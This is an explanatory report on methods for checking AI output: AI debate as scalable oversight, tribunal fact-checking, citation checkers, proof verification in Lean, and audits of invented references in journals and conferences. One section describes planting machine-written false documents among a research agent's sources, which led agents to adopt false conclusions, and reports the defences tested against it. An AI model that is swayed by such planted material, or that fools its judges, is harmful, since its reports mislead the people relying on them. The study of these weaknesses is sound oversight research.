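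A judge who heard only from the defender would have seen a genuine quotation and might well have accepted the claim. The debate would have failed if the opposing model had overlooked the second passage or the report had left it out.

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help. Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without help. The researchers also tested a single model adviser that argued for one answer and was wrong half the time. With this adviser, human judges were right 78% of the time and model judges 54%. Both methods had the same word limit, so debate's advantage did not come from giving judges more to read.

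Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and using the one that another model rated most convincing. Model judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. This supports the idea that truth has an advantage when someone can answer back. In the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, no second model could object, and selecting replies for persuasiveness made the claims less accurate.

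### Contested and unfamiliar claims

People already have opinions about many factual claims, but not about an obscure short story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims about the disease. GPT-4o models argued over each claim using reference sources, and participants could question them. Participants gave a verdict before and after the exchange.

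Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied 507 people in five groups. The topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Unlike Khan and colleagues, the researchers did not give the debaters a source hidden from the judge.

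The table shows how often human judges were right in the three experiments, first without help and then with it.

| Experiment | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues: stories | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues: COVID-19 | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues: science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The gain was smaller outside the story task. Carro and colleagues found a statistically significant 16-point improvement, but scores started below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that only confused people would also have moved them towards 50%. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged these debates, and with that many judges, a final score of 57.6% could be due to chance.

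The comparison also favors debate because the single adviser was right only half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens this setup to the ordinary one of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, but on many subjects a chatbot is right far more often. Rahman and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the difference this makes. Their participants finished with the right verdict in about 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. At those rates, people with an adviser that is right 90% of the time would be right about 79% of the time, compared with 70% after a debate. The two methods would do equally well with an adviser that is right about 70% of the time. Debate therefore looks most useful for questions that models often get wrong, or when an adviser may have a reason to mislead.

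### Does the better speaker win?

Judges may reward eloquence instead of evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with debates about four detective stories, in which one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, or to emphasise an early piece of information. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

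The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only rewritten versions that had swayed at least one of six model judges. None of the four techniques had a statistically clear effect by itself. Only 30% of people could identify the side with the altered speeches, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the truthful side always went first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the difference may be due to easier mysteries in the first pair rather than speaking order.

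Both debate and one-sided advice can mislead people. In Rahman and colleagues' study, participants with mainstream views switched from a right verdict to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of single-adviser sessions. The adviser did the most harm when it argued for a false answer to participants who had started with the right one. In those sessions, mainstream participants gave up the right answer about 60% of the time and sceptical participants about 39%.

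Some advantages of a better speaker are easy to limit. Khan and colleagues found that model judges preferred longer arguments even when these were worse, so they gave both sides the same word limit. They also showed model judges each debate twice, reversing the order the second time. Asking judges about the evidence might help too. Liu and colleagues' participants were right 77% of the time when they mentioned physical evidence in explaining their verdict, and 46% when they did not. This is only a correlation, and people who reason well may be more likely to mention evidence.

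Several judges can do better than one if they vote separately. When Carro and colleagues combined their participants' verdicts into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting participants discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

### Models as judges

Human judges are too slow and expensive to review most machine-written text, so an institution would probably want models to judge at least some debates. Results with model judges have so far been inconsistent. In Rahman and colleagues' study of COVID-19 claims, model judges scored 69.8% after a debate, about the same as people. The models scored 78.5% when the researchers gave them the backgrounds and beliefs of human participants.

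In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Debate may not help a strong judge that can already answer correctly or a weak one that cannot follow the argument.

Models on panels also tended to conform to the majority. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, a judge in the minority changed its answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority. The requirement to agree lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But discussion improved the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%.

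Weak judges may do better if the models cooperate instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together before a judge assessed the result. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered two stronger judges' accuracy by 3.7% and 2.8%. The comparison used a single pair of models, so the differences may not hold for other pairs.

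Success may also depend on how far the debaters surpass the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four kinds of supervision. Debate had the highest success rate when the gap in ability was held constant, but success declined for all four as the supervised system became stronger. This trend is a serious concern because debate was originally meant to supervise models far more capable than the judge.

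### Opposition, computation or evidence

A debate uses more computation than a single answer and can give the judge more evidence. Either could improve accuracy even if arguing opposing sides doesn't help.

Khan and colleagues separated the effect of evidence from that of arguments by changing what the debaters could write. Model judges did best when they saw only quotations from the story, worse when they saw quotations and arguments, and worst when they saw only arguments. For these judges, adding arguments to the quotations helped the wrong side more than the right one.

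Experiments in which the judge already has the same information as the debaters have had similar results. Carro and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that debate has not consistently beaten judges answering alone in these experiments. They also cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues in which debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

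*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of computation directly. Models received 300 real claims, each with a fixed set of passages, and could not search for more. Some passages came from fact-checkers' work on the claim and others from work on different claims. For each claim, the model had to decide whether the evidence supported it, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient.

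In one method, called a "Tribunal", two models separately proposed findings for or against the claim, with quotations, and a program checked that each quotation was in the passages. Another model, the auditor, then judged what the quotations established without knowing how the proposers had interpreted them. A program worked out the verdict from the remaining findings, or abstained if there were none. The small and large models in the table have 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

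| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, asked once | 186 | 3,754 |
| Large model, asked once | 156 | 3,824 |
| Small model, majority of five answers | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal of small models | 164 | 17,244 |
| Small model, overruled whenever the Tribunal reached a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 |

Asking the small model five times was therefore as good as combining it with the Tribunal, and cost slightly less. The Tribunal alone did worse than the small model asked once, mainly because it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the small model had judged correctly. When the Tribunal reached a verdict, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the small model asked once.

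The large model did badly because it too often answered that the evidence was insufficient. In one case it would not accept a report of two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque, because the passage did not name them. Pavlíček and colleagues had developed the instructions with the small model, so different instructions might have closed the gap.

The auditor influenced the Tribunal's verdicts more than the models that proposed the findings did. Choosing an auditor from a different developer did not make its errors more independent of the original judge's, which limits what an extra reviewer can add. The large model's mistakes were more similar to those of a model from another developer than to those of the small model from the same developer.

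These results suggest that when every model has the same evidence, opposition adds little accuracy over using the same computation to generate repeated answers. They are consistent with Khan and colleagues' result, because the judges in that experiment could not see the story. Opposition helped there by giving each answer an advocate with a reason to find the relevant passage. A single adviser arguing for the wrong answer has an incentive to omit that passage, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites earlier research in which many judges made mistakes because an adviser had obscured the evidence.

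Unlike a vote, the Tribunal also leaves a record of the quotations behind each verdict. This could save a human reviewer time, but the record can itself be plausible and misleading. In another part of the experiment, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims. The Tribunal still reached a verdict on 38 of the 300 claims. One was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The Tribunal declared it false after quoting an unrelated news story about a prank website called React 365. The auditor accepted the quotation, which was genuine.

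## Tests of automated checking, from citation tools to formal proof

The program in Pavlíček and colleagues' experiment could confirm that a quotation was genuine, but not that it was relevant. Other automated checks on ordinary prose have similar limits. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check an entire argument once someone has translated it into a formal language.

### Whether a source exists

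A citation checker looks up a document's references in databases of published work, such as Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It extracts each reference and splits it into parts such as the title, authors, journal, year and, in many cases, DOI (a permanent code that identifies one publication). It then compares the reference with the closest match in the databases. If the details agree, it marks the reference as verified. If it finds nothing similar, or the DOI belongs to a different article, it flags the reference for a person to examine.

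A citation checker has to allow for small differences, because real references contain typing errors and shortened titles, and a checker that requires an exact match will flag many of them. But a lenient checker may accept an invented title that resembles a real one.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checkers on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They examined every reference by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong titles, mismatched authors, incorrect DOIs and sources they could not verify.

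| Checker | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one of the 33 problems but flagged half of the sound references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed 15 problems. Badalova and Mayr list several practical limits, including mistakes in extracting references from PDFs and gaps in the databases. HalluCiteChecker, for example, searches three collections that mainly cover computing, mathematics and the natural sciences, so it might flag a real history book. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from one document, so the ranking could change with other papers.

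False alarms are a particular problem when invented references are rare. A hypothetical checker that detects 95% of invented references and wrongly flags 2% of real ones would raise far fewer false alarms than any of these five. Suppose a journal runs it on 10,000 references, 39 of them invented, which is the rate Badalova and Mayr quote for arXiv, a large archive of papers posted before peer review. The checker finds about 37 of the 39 but also flags about 199 of the 9,961 real references. Only 37 of its 236 flags are right, roughly one in six.

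Most flagged references are not fabricated, but the checker still saves an editor a lot of time. At two minutes per reference, examining the 236 flagged ones takes about eight hours, compared with 333 hours for the whole list. The checker misses about two fabricated references.

The same checker's flags would be far more reliable in a text with many invented references. If 40 of 100 references were invented, the checker would find 38 of them and wrongly flag about one real reference, so nearly every flag would be right. An institution therefore needs a rough idea of how common invented references are in its documents before deciding how to act on a flag.

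Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, ran a checker on 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two search tools for academic papers. It found confident matches for 93 and flagged seven as particularly suspicious. All seven were real works, so every flag was a false alarm. Some had no DOI, the index listed some under the title of a different version, and one was missing a word from its title, so that "Cite Unseen" became "Unseen".

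Tools such as these rarely invent references because ordinary code controls which ones appear. Tay describes a typical design, in which the tool searches an index of papers and labels the results R1, R2 and so on. The language model writes an answer using those labels. A script then checks that every label belongs to a paper the search returned, and if one does not, the model has to write the answer again. Finally, the code replaces each label with the paper's details and a link.

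The design depends on an accurate index. If an invented paper gets into the index, the tool can cite it like any other. The script also cannot check whether the model has described a paper correctly. In an early benchmark, Magesh and colleagues found errors in 17% to 33% of answers from legal research tools that used retrieval.

### Whether the source supports the claim

An institution could give a second model the claim and the source and ask whether the source supports the claim. This works best when the error is in the main part of the claim, and it can miss errors in secondary details. For example, a trial report might state that a drug lowered blood pressure by nine points in men and six in women, while a draft says that it lowered blood pressure in both sexes, but more in women. A model that checks only the main assertion, that the drug lowered blood pressure in both sexes, will accept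 the draft.

Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, suspected that models take this shortcut and that existing tests could not reveal it, because the false claims in those tests usually had an obvious error in the main part. They used a model to generate new claims with the main part right and an error elsewhere, often in how several facts fitted together. People then removed any claims that were ambiguous or accidentally true, leaving about 200 for each of three kinds of evidence: clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts.

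All eight commercial models tested did worse on these claims than on ordinary false ones. The table shows how three of them did on charts, where the differences were often largest.

| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | Partly false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 75.6% | 87.3% | 60.6% |

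Gemini accepted about 40% of the partly false claims. The other two models caught more of them but also rejected nearly half of the true claims, so they may simply have been stricter. Text was easier to check; on clinical trial reports, GPT-5.4 accepted 80.2% of true claims and rejected 88.7% of partly false ones.

Liu and colleagues then told Gemini to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part of it. Gemini rejected more claims, both true and false, and its mix of errors became more like Claude's. Listing the relevant facts for the models did not consistently help either. The models did better when the researchers also explained how those facts combined, which suggests that they could find the evidence but had trouble combining it.

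An institution can therefore choose a lenient checker that misses subtle errors or a strict one that questions many sound claims, but it cannot fix both problems by rewording the instructions. Newer, stronger models were available by autumn 2026 and may balance the two better.

### Whether the claim is true

A claim can match its source and still be false if the source is wrong. This is a growing concern with research agents, programs that plan a series of searches, read what they find and write a long report. The false page may be one of dozens the agent reads, and the person who receives the report may never see it.

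*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026) tested what happens when an agent comes across such a page. For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers chose a false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it. The documents imitated papers, news articles, blogs and social media posts, and named institutions of varying authority as their source. Five models with web search then fact-checked each document, and the researchers kept only those that all five judged misleading. They added these documents to the pages the agents could retrieve, without publishing anything on the open web.

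The experiment used two open-source agent programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three language models. Without the planted documents, no report adopted the false conclusion. With one document, an average of 54.7% did. Reports that mentioned the conclusion without endorsing it did not count. Adding more documents made little difference.

How a false document was presented mattered more than its position in the search results. The agent adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the document was written like a scientific paper, compared with 37.5% when it was written like a social media post. Timing mattered even more. The rate was 85.5% when the document arrived just before the agent wrote its report and 40.5% when it was there from the start, perhaps because later searches gave the agent a chance to find contrary evidence. Information added to a draft at the last minute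 may therefore need the closest check.

All three models behind the agents were also among the five fact-checkers. They had recognised each of these documents as misleading when asked about it directly, yet they often relied on them while writing a report.

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences with DeerFlow. Before the research, they instructed it to treat retrieved information as unverified until other evidence supported it, to rely on primary or independent sources for important claims, and to qualify or omit weakly supported ones. After the research, a second agent running on the same model searched for evidence on each claim in the finished report and corrected the report where necessary. The ranges in the table cover the three language models.

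| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction before the research | 37–57% |
| Claim-by-claim check after the research | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Using both defences together worked best for two of the models. For the third, Intern-S1-Pro, the rate was 62%, slightly worse than with either defence alone. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation. The researchers did not test a second agent with a separate collection.

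The results measure how easily agents can be misled, not how often they encounter such pages in ordinary use. The effect does not seem limited to open-source programs. Google's Gemini Deep Research, which could still search the live web, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one planted document and 54% when given three. But the researchers had to supply the documents as local files, which an agent might reasonably trust more than a random web page.

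False information can also enter through the user's question. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) gave four small models arithmetic problems and added to each question a detail that the problem did not support. When a question mentioned that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for his total in dollars, a model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the question mentioned that Jones sold each item for $3, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42. The four models called the question unanswerable 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the detail could be used in the calculation.

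It was sensible for the models to accept a price that the person had just stated, and nobody had told them to reject details missing from the original problem. The added details were also unsupported rather than demonstrably false. But Madiraju did use false information in another test. He took a model's working and either deleted a number or replaced it with a wrong one that the model could have checked against the problem. When the number was near the end of the working, the model still reached the right answer 97.9% of the time after a deletion, but only 34.5% after a replacement.

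The order reversed when the largest model judged other solutions instead of producing its own. It rejected 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact, but only 4.7% of those with a missing step. Some of the latter may have deserved to pass, because a reader could often work out what was missing. The models were also far smaller than leading commercial systems, and within each family the larger model was better at noticing usable but unsupported details. An organisation that tests a checking tool should plant wrong figures as well as remove necessary ones, because the tool may detect one kind of error much better than the other.

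### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. A computer checks that every step of a proof follows from Lean's basic assumptions, called axioms, or from results it has already checked. If a step does not follow, the proof fails to compile. An author can get past a gap by marking it with the keyword "sorry" or by adding the missing claim as a new axiom, but a reader can search the code for both.

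Lean guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what it should. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a faulty definition counted every odd number as prime, the statement would be trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof, even though it establishes nothing about real primes.

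Checking the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking the whole proof. A mathematician who trusts Lean may have to read a few pages carefully instead of several hundred. But the definitions can build on one another, and an error in an early one affects everything after it.

Automated checking can also miss errors when a model translates a written proof into Lean, because the Lean proof can be valid even if the written one is not. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The theorem is true, but the written proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x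 + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof that compiled.

The problem also arose in one of the most prominent machine-written proofs. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It published a paper claiming that solutions can break down, along with a Lean version. Bastounis and his co-authors found that the two did not match. One estimate in the paper requires four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the Lean version requires five and so proves a weaker result. Another estimate, for pressure, differs in its formula and its argument.

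Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, mathematicians can accept the main result, but anyone who borrows an intermediate step from the paper still needs to check it.

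The same three mathematicians also argue that no computer program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. People can still check a particular translation, and models can help them. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to examine the estimate with the extra derivative, it identified the mismatch in under four minutes.

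### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A month after the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI tested these methods on a much larger scale. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company released 722 manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts form 372 families, which may group a main result with its consequences or with alternative proofs.

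Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported at the end of November that about 42% of the main results OpenAI published had a Lean version. If each family has one main result, roughly 156 had a formal proof and 216 did not. OpenAI warned that some results without a formal proof could contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing them in a batch of 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* lists problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations among the reasons.

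The accounts disagree about who found the errors. OpenAI says its own audit did, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Depending on which account is right, OpenAI either published before finishing its checks or missed the error when it ran them.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up about 2.4% of the release, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate. It includes only problems noticed in the first days, and some of the revisions were minor. Lean rejects a step that depends on a wrong sign, so such errors are most likely to remain in results without a formal proof, or in written proofs that differ from their Lean versions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some to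 contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the manuscripts without a Lean proof.

Poor writing makes the errors harder to find. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University, whose article appeared in Portuguese as Superinteressante's *"Matematicalipse"?*, describes a senior colleague who could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, found that the papers he looked at cited other mathematicians better than earlier ones had.

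Lee also asked an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the manuscripts. Its response described at least one prominent result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. This is a reason to look more closely, but it is far weaker evidence than a failed formal proof, because a language model can also misjudge a correct argument.

Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the 722 manuscripts are the results the company judged significant enough to release. Without the rest, outsiders can't tell how often the model produced convincing but wrong proofs, so they don't know how suspicious to be of the next one.

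OpenAI changed its approach when it announced more results on 26 October. It recruited outside experts to examine and explain the model's work in computer science and physics. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that these groups will also make sure earlier researchers receive credit. One result concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. Five physicists are holding back the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced it is correct. This puts review before publication, as critics of the earlier release had wanted, but until then nobody outside the group can check the claim. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London three days after the announcement, many mathematicians criticised AI companies for their secrecy and for the flood of unreadable papers.

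Formalisation has so far reduced the need for expert readers but not removed it. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which described attempts at ten research-level problems, acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By autumn, Lean could verify many formal statements, but mathematicians still had to check that those statements matched the papers and judge the results that had no formal version.

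### Novelty, credit and research quality

Formal verification can show that a proof is correct, but not that it is new. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers said that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, had labelled them "open" because he did not know of a solution. Lean could have verified all of those proofs without revealing that they were already known, because it does not compare proofs with earlier publications.

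Borrowed ideas are harder to detect than a solution that someone has already published. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described each of its ten results as resolving a long-standing problem or making substantial progress on one. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A search for the theorem might not have found those papers, because they contained the ideas but not the finished result. The experts recognised the ideas because they knew the field.

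Disputes can also concern unpublished information. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, accused OpenAI of gaining access to their data and using their ideas, which the company denied. Inspecting the proof cannot settle that disagreement, so an investigator would need dated drafts and records of the data the model had processed.

Anthropic faces a similar question about credit in an experimental science. In September 2026 the company said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to *The New York Times*, a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Laboratory tests can show whether the enzymes work as described, but to divide the credit, someone would have to compare the group's notes with its Claude conversations to see which ideas came first.

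Judging whether research is any good is harder still to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Automated tests can establish that a program runs, but somebody has to decide whether its experiments answer the question. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fall short, and the original authors might have favoured their own approach. Other experts could judge the work more fairly if they did not know which version a machine had produced.

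## The record in scientific publishing

Scientific journals have long relied on peer review, in which an editor sends a submitted paper to several researchers in the field, who recommend whether to publish it and what to change. Many authors also post an unreviewed version, or preprint, on a server such as arXiv, where volunteer moderators look over each submission but don't review it in depth. Because a cited article either exists or does not, invented references give a rough measure of how well these checks work.

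### Counting references that match nothing

The broadest count is in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv (a biology server), SSRN (working papers in law and the social sciences), and a random tenth of PubMed Central (an archive of published journal articles).

The researchers first looked up each title in an index built from two large databases of academic work, which matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to help set aside entries that were not academic works and repair titles that software had extracted badly. That left 1.54% unmatched, some of which they found on Google Scholar.

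Because the databases have gaps, Zhao and colleagues estimated the overall rate of invented references instead of labeling individual ones. They took the unmatched rate before late 2022, which had been fairly stable, as the normal rate of error and treated any later excess as invention. For example, if 1.0% of references matched nothing in 2021 and 1.4% in 2025, the estimated rate of invention in 2025 would be 0.4%.

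| Collection | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The monthly figures add up to about 12,700. Nearly two thirds of these references were in peer-reviewed articles in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the trends continued to December and estimated 146,932 invented references for all of 2025. This figure is a partly extrapolated excess over a baseline, not a count of individually identified fakes.

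The estimate of invented references is probably too low. The method tests only whether a title exists, so a real title with invented authors passes. It also accepts a title that several papers cite on Google Scholar, even if no one can find the work itself, so an invented reference that other authors have copied may count as real. Some real references may have been counted as invented if the databases had not yet indexed the newest works. But slow indexing would not easily explain why invented references were more common in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of machine writing, and in fields where such writing was more common.

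Most affected papers look ordinary. On arXiv, the share of papers in which a few references (up to 10%) matched nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half matched nothing rose by only 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors ask a model for references, get a mix of real and invented ones, and use some without checking them.

Inexperienced authors were more likely to cite invented references. Last-named authors on arXiv papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers, and about a third had published none. By 2025 they were publishing about as much as the others. Invented references were also more common in papers with one author or a small team. Larger teams have more people who might notice a strange reference, though they may also differ in experience and field.

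### What moderators and reviewers stop

Zhao and colleagues, who include arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, also had access to 30,981 manuscripts that the server's moderators had rejected. Invented references were 4.5 times as common in the rejected manuscripts as in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv passed moderation.

Both figures can be true because moderators accept most of what they receive. Suppose they reject 6 of every 100 papers, and the rejected papers average 4.5 invented references each while the accepted ones average 1. Moderators then stop 27 of the 121 invented references, or about 22%. They would have to reject far more papers, or check the references, to stop most of the invented ones. arXiv did not design moderation to audit reference lists, and the moderators were presumably rejecting these papers for other faults.

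Journals did little better with the papers they published. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references with the versions later published in journals. They estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review, editing and the authors' own revisions.

That figure understates the effect of peer review because it leaves out papers that journals rejected, which may have included many of the worst manuscripts. Some of the references may also have been real works missing from the databases, which journals had no reason to remove. Even so, a reader of the published papers would find most of the invented references still in place.

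A journal's standing is a limited guide to whether its references are real. Invented references were markedly less common in the top tenth of biomedical journals by impact and markedly more common in the bottom tenth, but there was no steady trend among the rest.

Peer review also leaves most conclusions largely unchanged. According to 72news.ru's *Число научных препринтов выросло на четверть за год* (2026), which relays a report in *Nature*, the neuroscientist Ruslan Rust and colleagues compared about 73,000 biomedical preprints with their reviewed versions. The main conclusions changed substantially in only 10% of cases, and changes more often made them more cautious. The team used AI to compare only the abstracts, and again could include only papers that a journal had accepted. The result could mean that most of these preprints were sound, or that reviewers missed their errors.

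### Audits of conference papers

In computer science, the most prestigious place to publish is often a conference. Organisers send submissions to reviewers and publish the accepted papers as proceedings. Several teams have searched these proceedings for invented references and confirmed by hand that each one they identified was fake.

In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe examined 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. They looked for references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences but matched no title in the databases they used. They found 4,104 such references in 2,950 papers and checked the references by hand. They counted a reference as invented if they could find no such work, or if at least two of its main details were wrong.

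NeurIPS is one of the largest machine learning conferences. GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI text, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025 and had its staff check the references its software flagged. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed the 100 invented references GPTZero reported.

In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) did similar work on computing education research. They compared the 2025 and 2026 proceedings of SIGCSE, the field's main American symposium, and found that invented references had risen from 3 to 17.

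| Conference papers | Papers with an invented reference | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | 20 | 0.3% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | 275 | 2.6% |
| NeurIPS, 2025 | 53 | 1.1% |
| SIGCSE symposium, 2026 | 7 | 2.3% |

Readers cannot use the table to rank the conferences, because each team searched differently and all may have missed cases. GPTZero also has a commercial interest in finding cases. The rise within one series of conferences is better evidence, because the same people used the same method for both years. At EMNLP in November 2025, the latest of the six language conferences, the share of affected papers reached 3.7%, and 105 of the 154 were in the two most selective parts of the programme.

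Medicine shows a similar trend. In 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit by Topaz and colleagues of more than 125 million references in biomedical papers. According to Denny and colleagues, the audit found that fabricated references had increased substantially between 2023 and early 2026.

### Why expert reviewers missed them

Three to five researchers reviewed each NeurIPS paper. Ansari suggests that a reviewer in a hurry relies on a few quick tests that invented references often pass, such as whether the title suits the subject, the authors are familiar names, or the link works. One reference in the set gave a valid arXiv number that belonged to a different paper by different people. Another listed nine authors who had published together in 2020, but gave the wrong title, volume and pages for their paper.

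Ansari reports that all 100 references had more than one of these features, an overlap he calls "compound deception." This finding is limited because his procedure assigned each reference both a main and a secondary category, and because he did all the sorting himself.

A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone checked the references. Two of the published references were unfinished templates, one of which named its author as "Firstname Lastname". Anyone who read such a reference would have noticed the problem, so the reviewers and the paper's authors had probably not read that part of the list.

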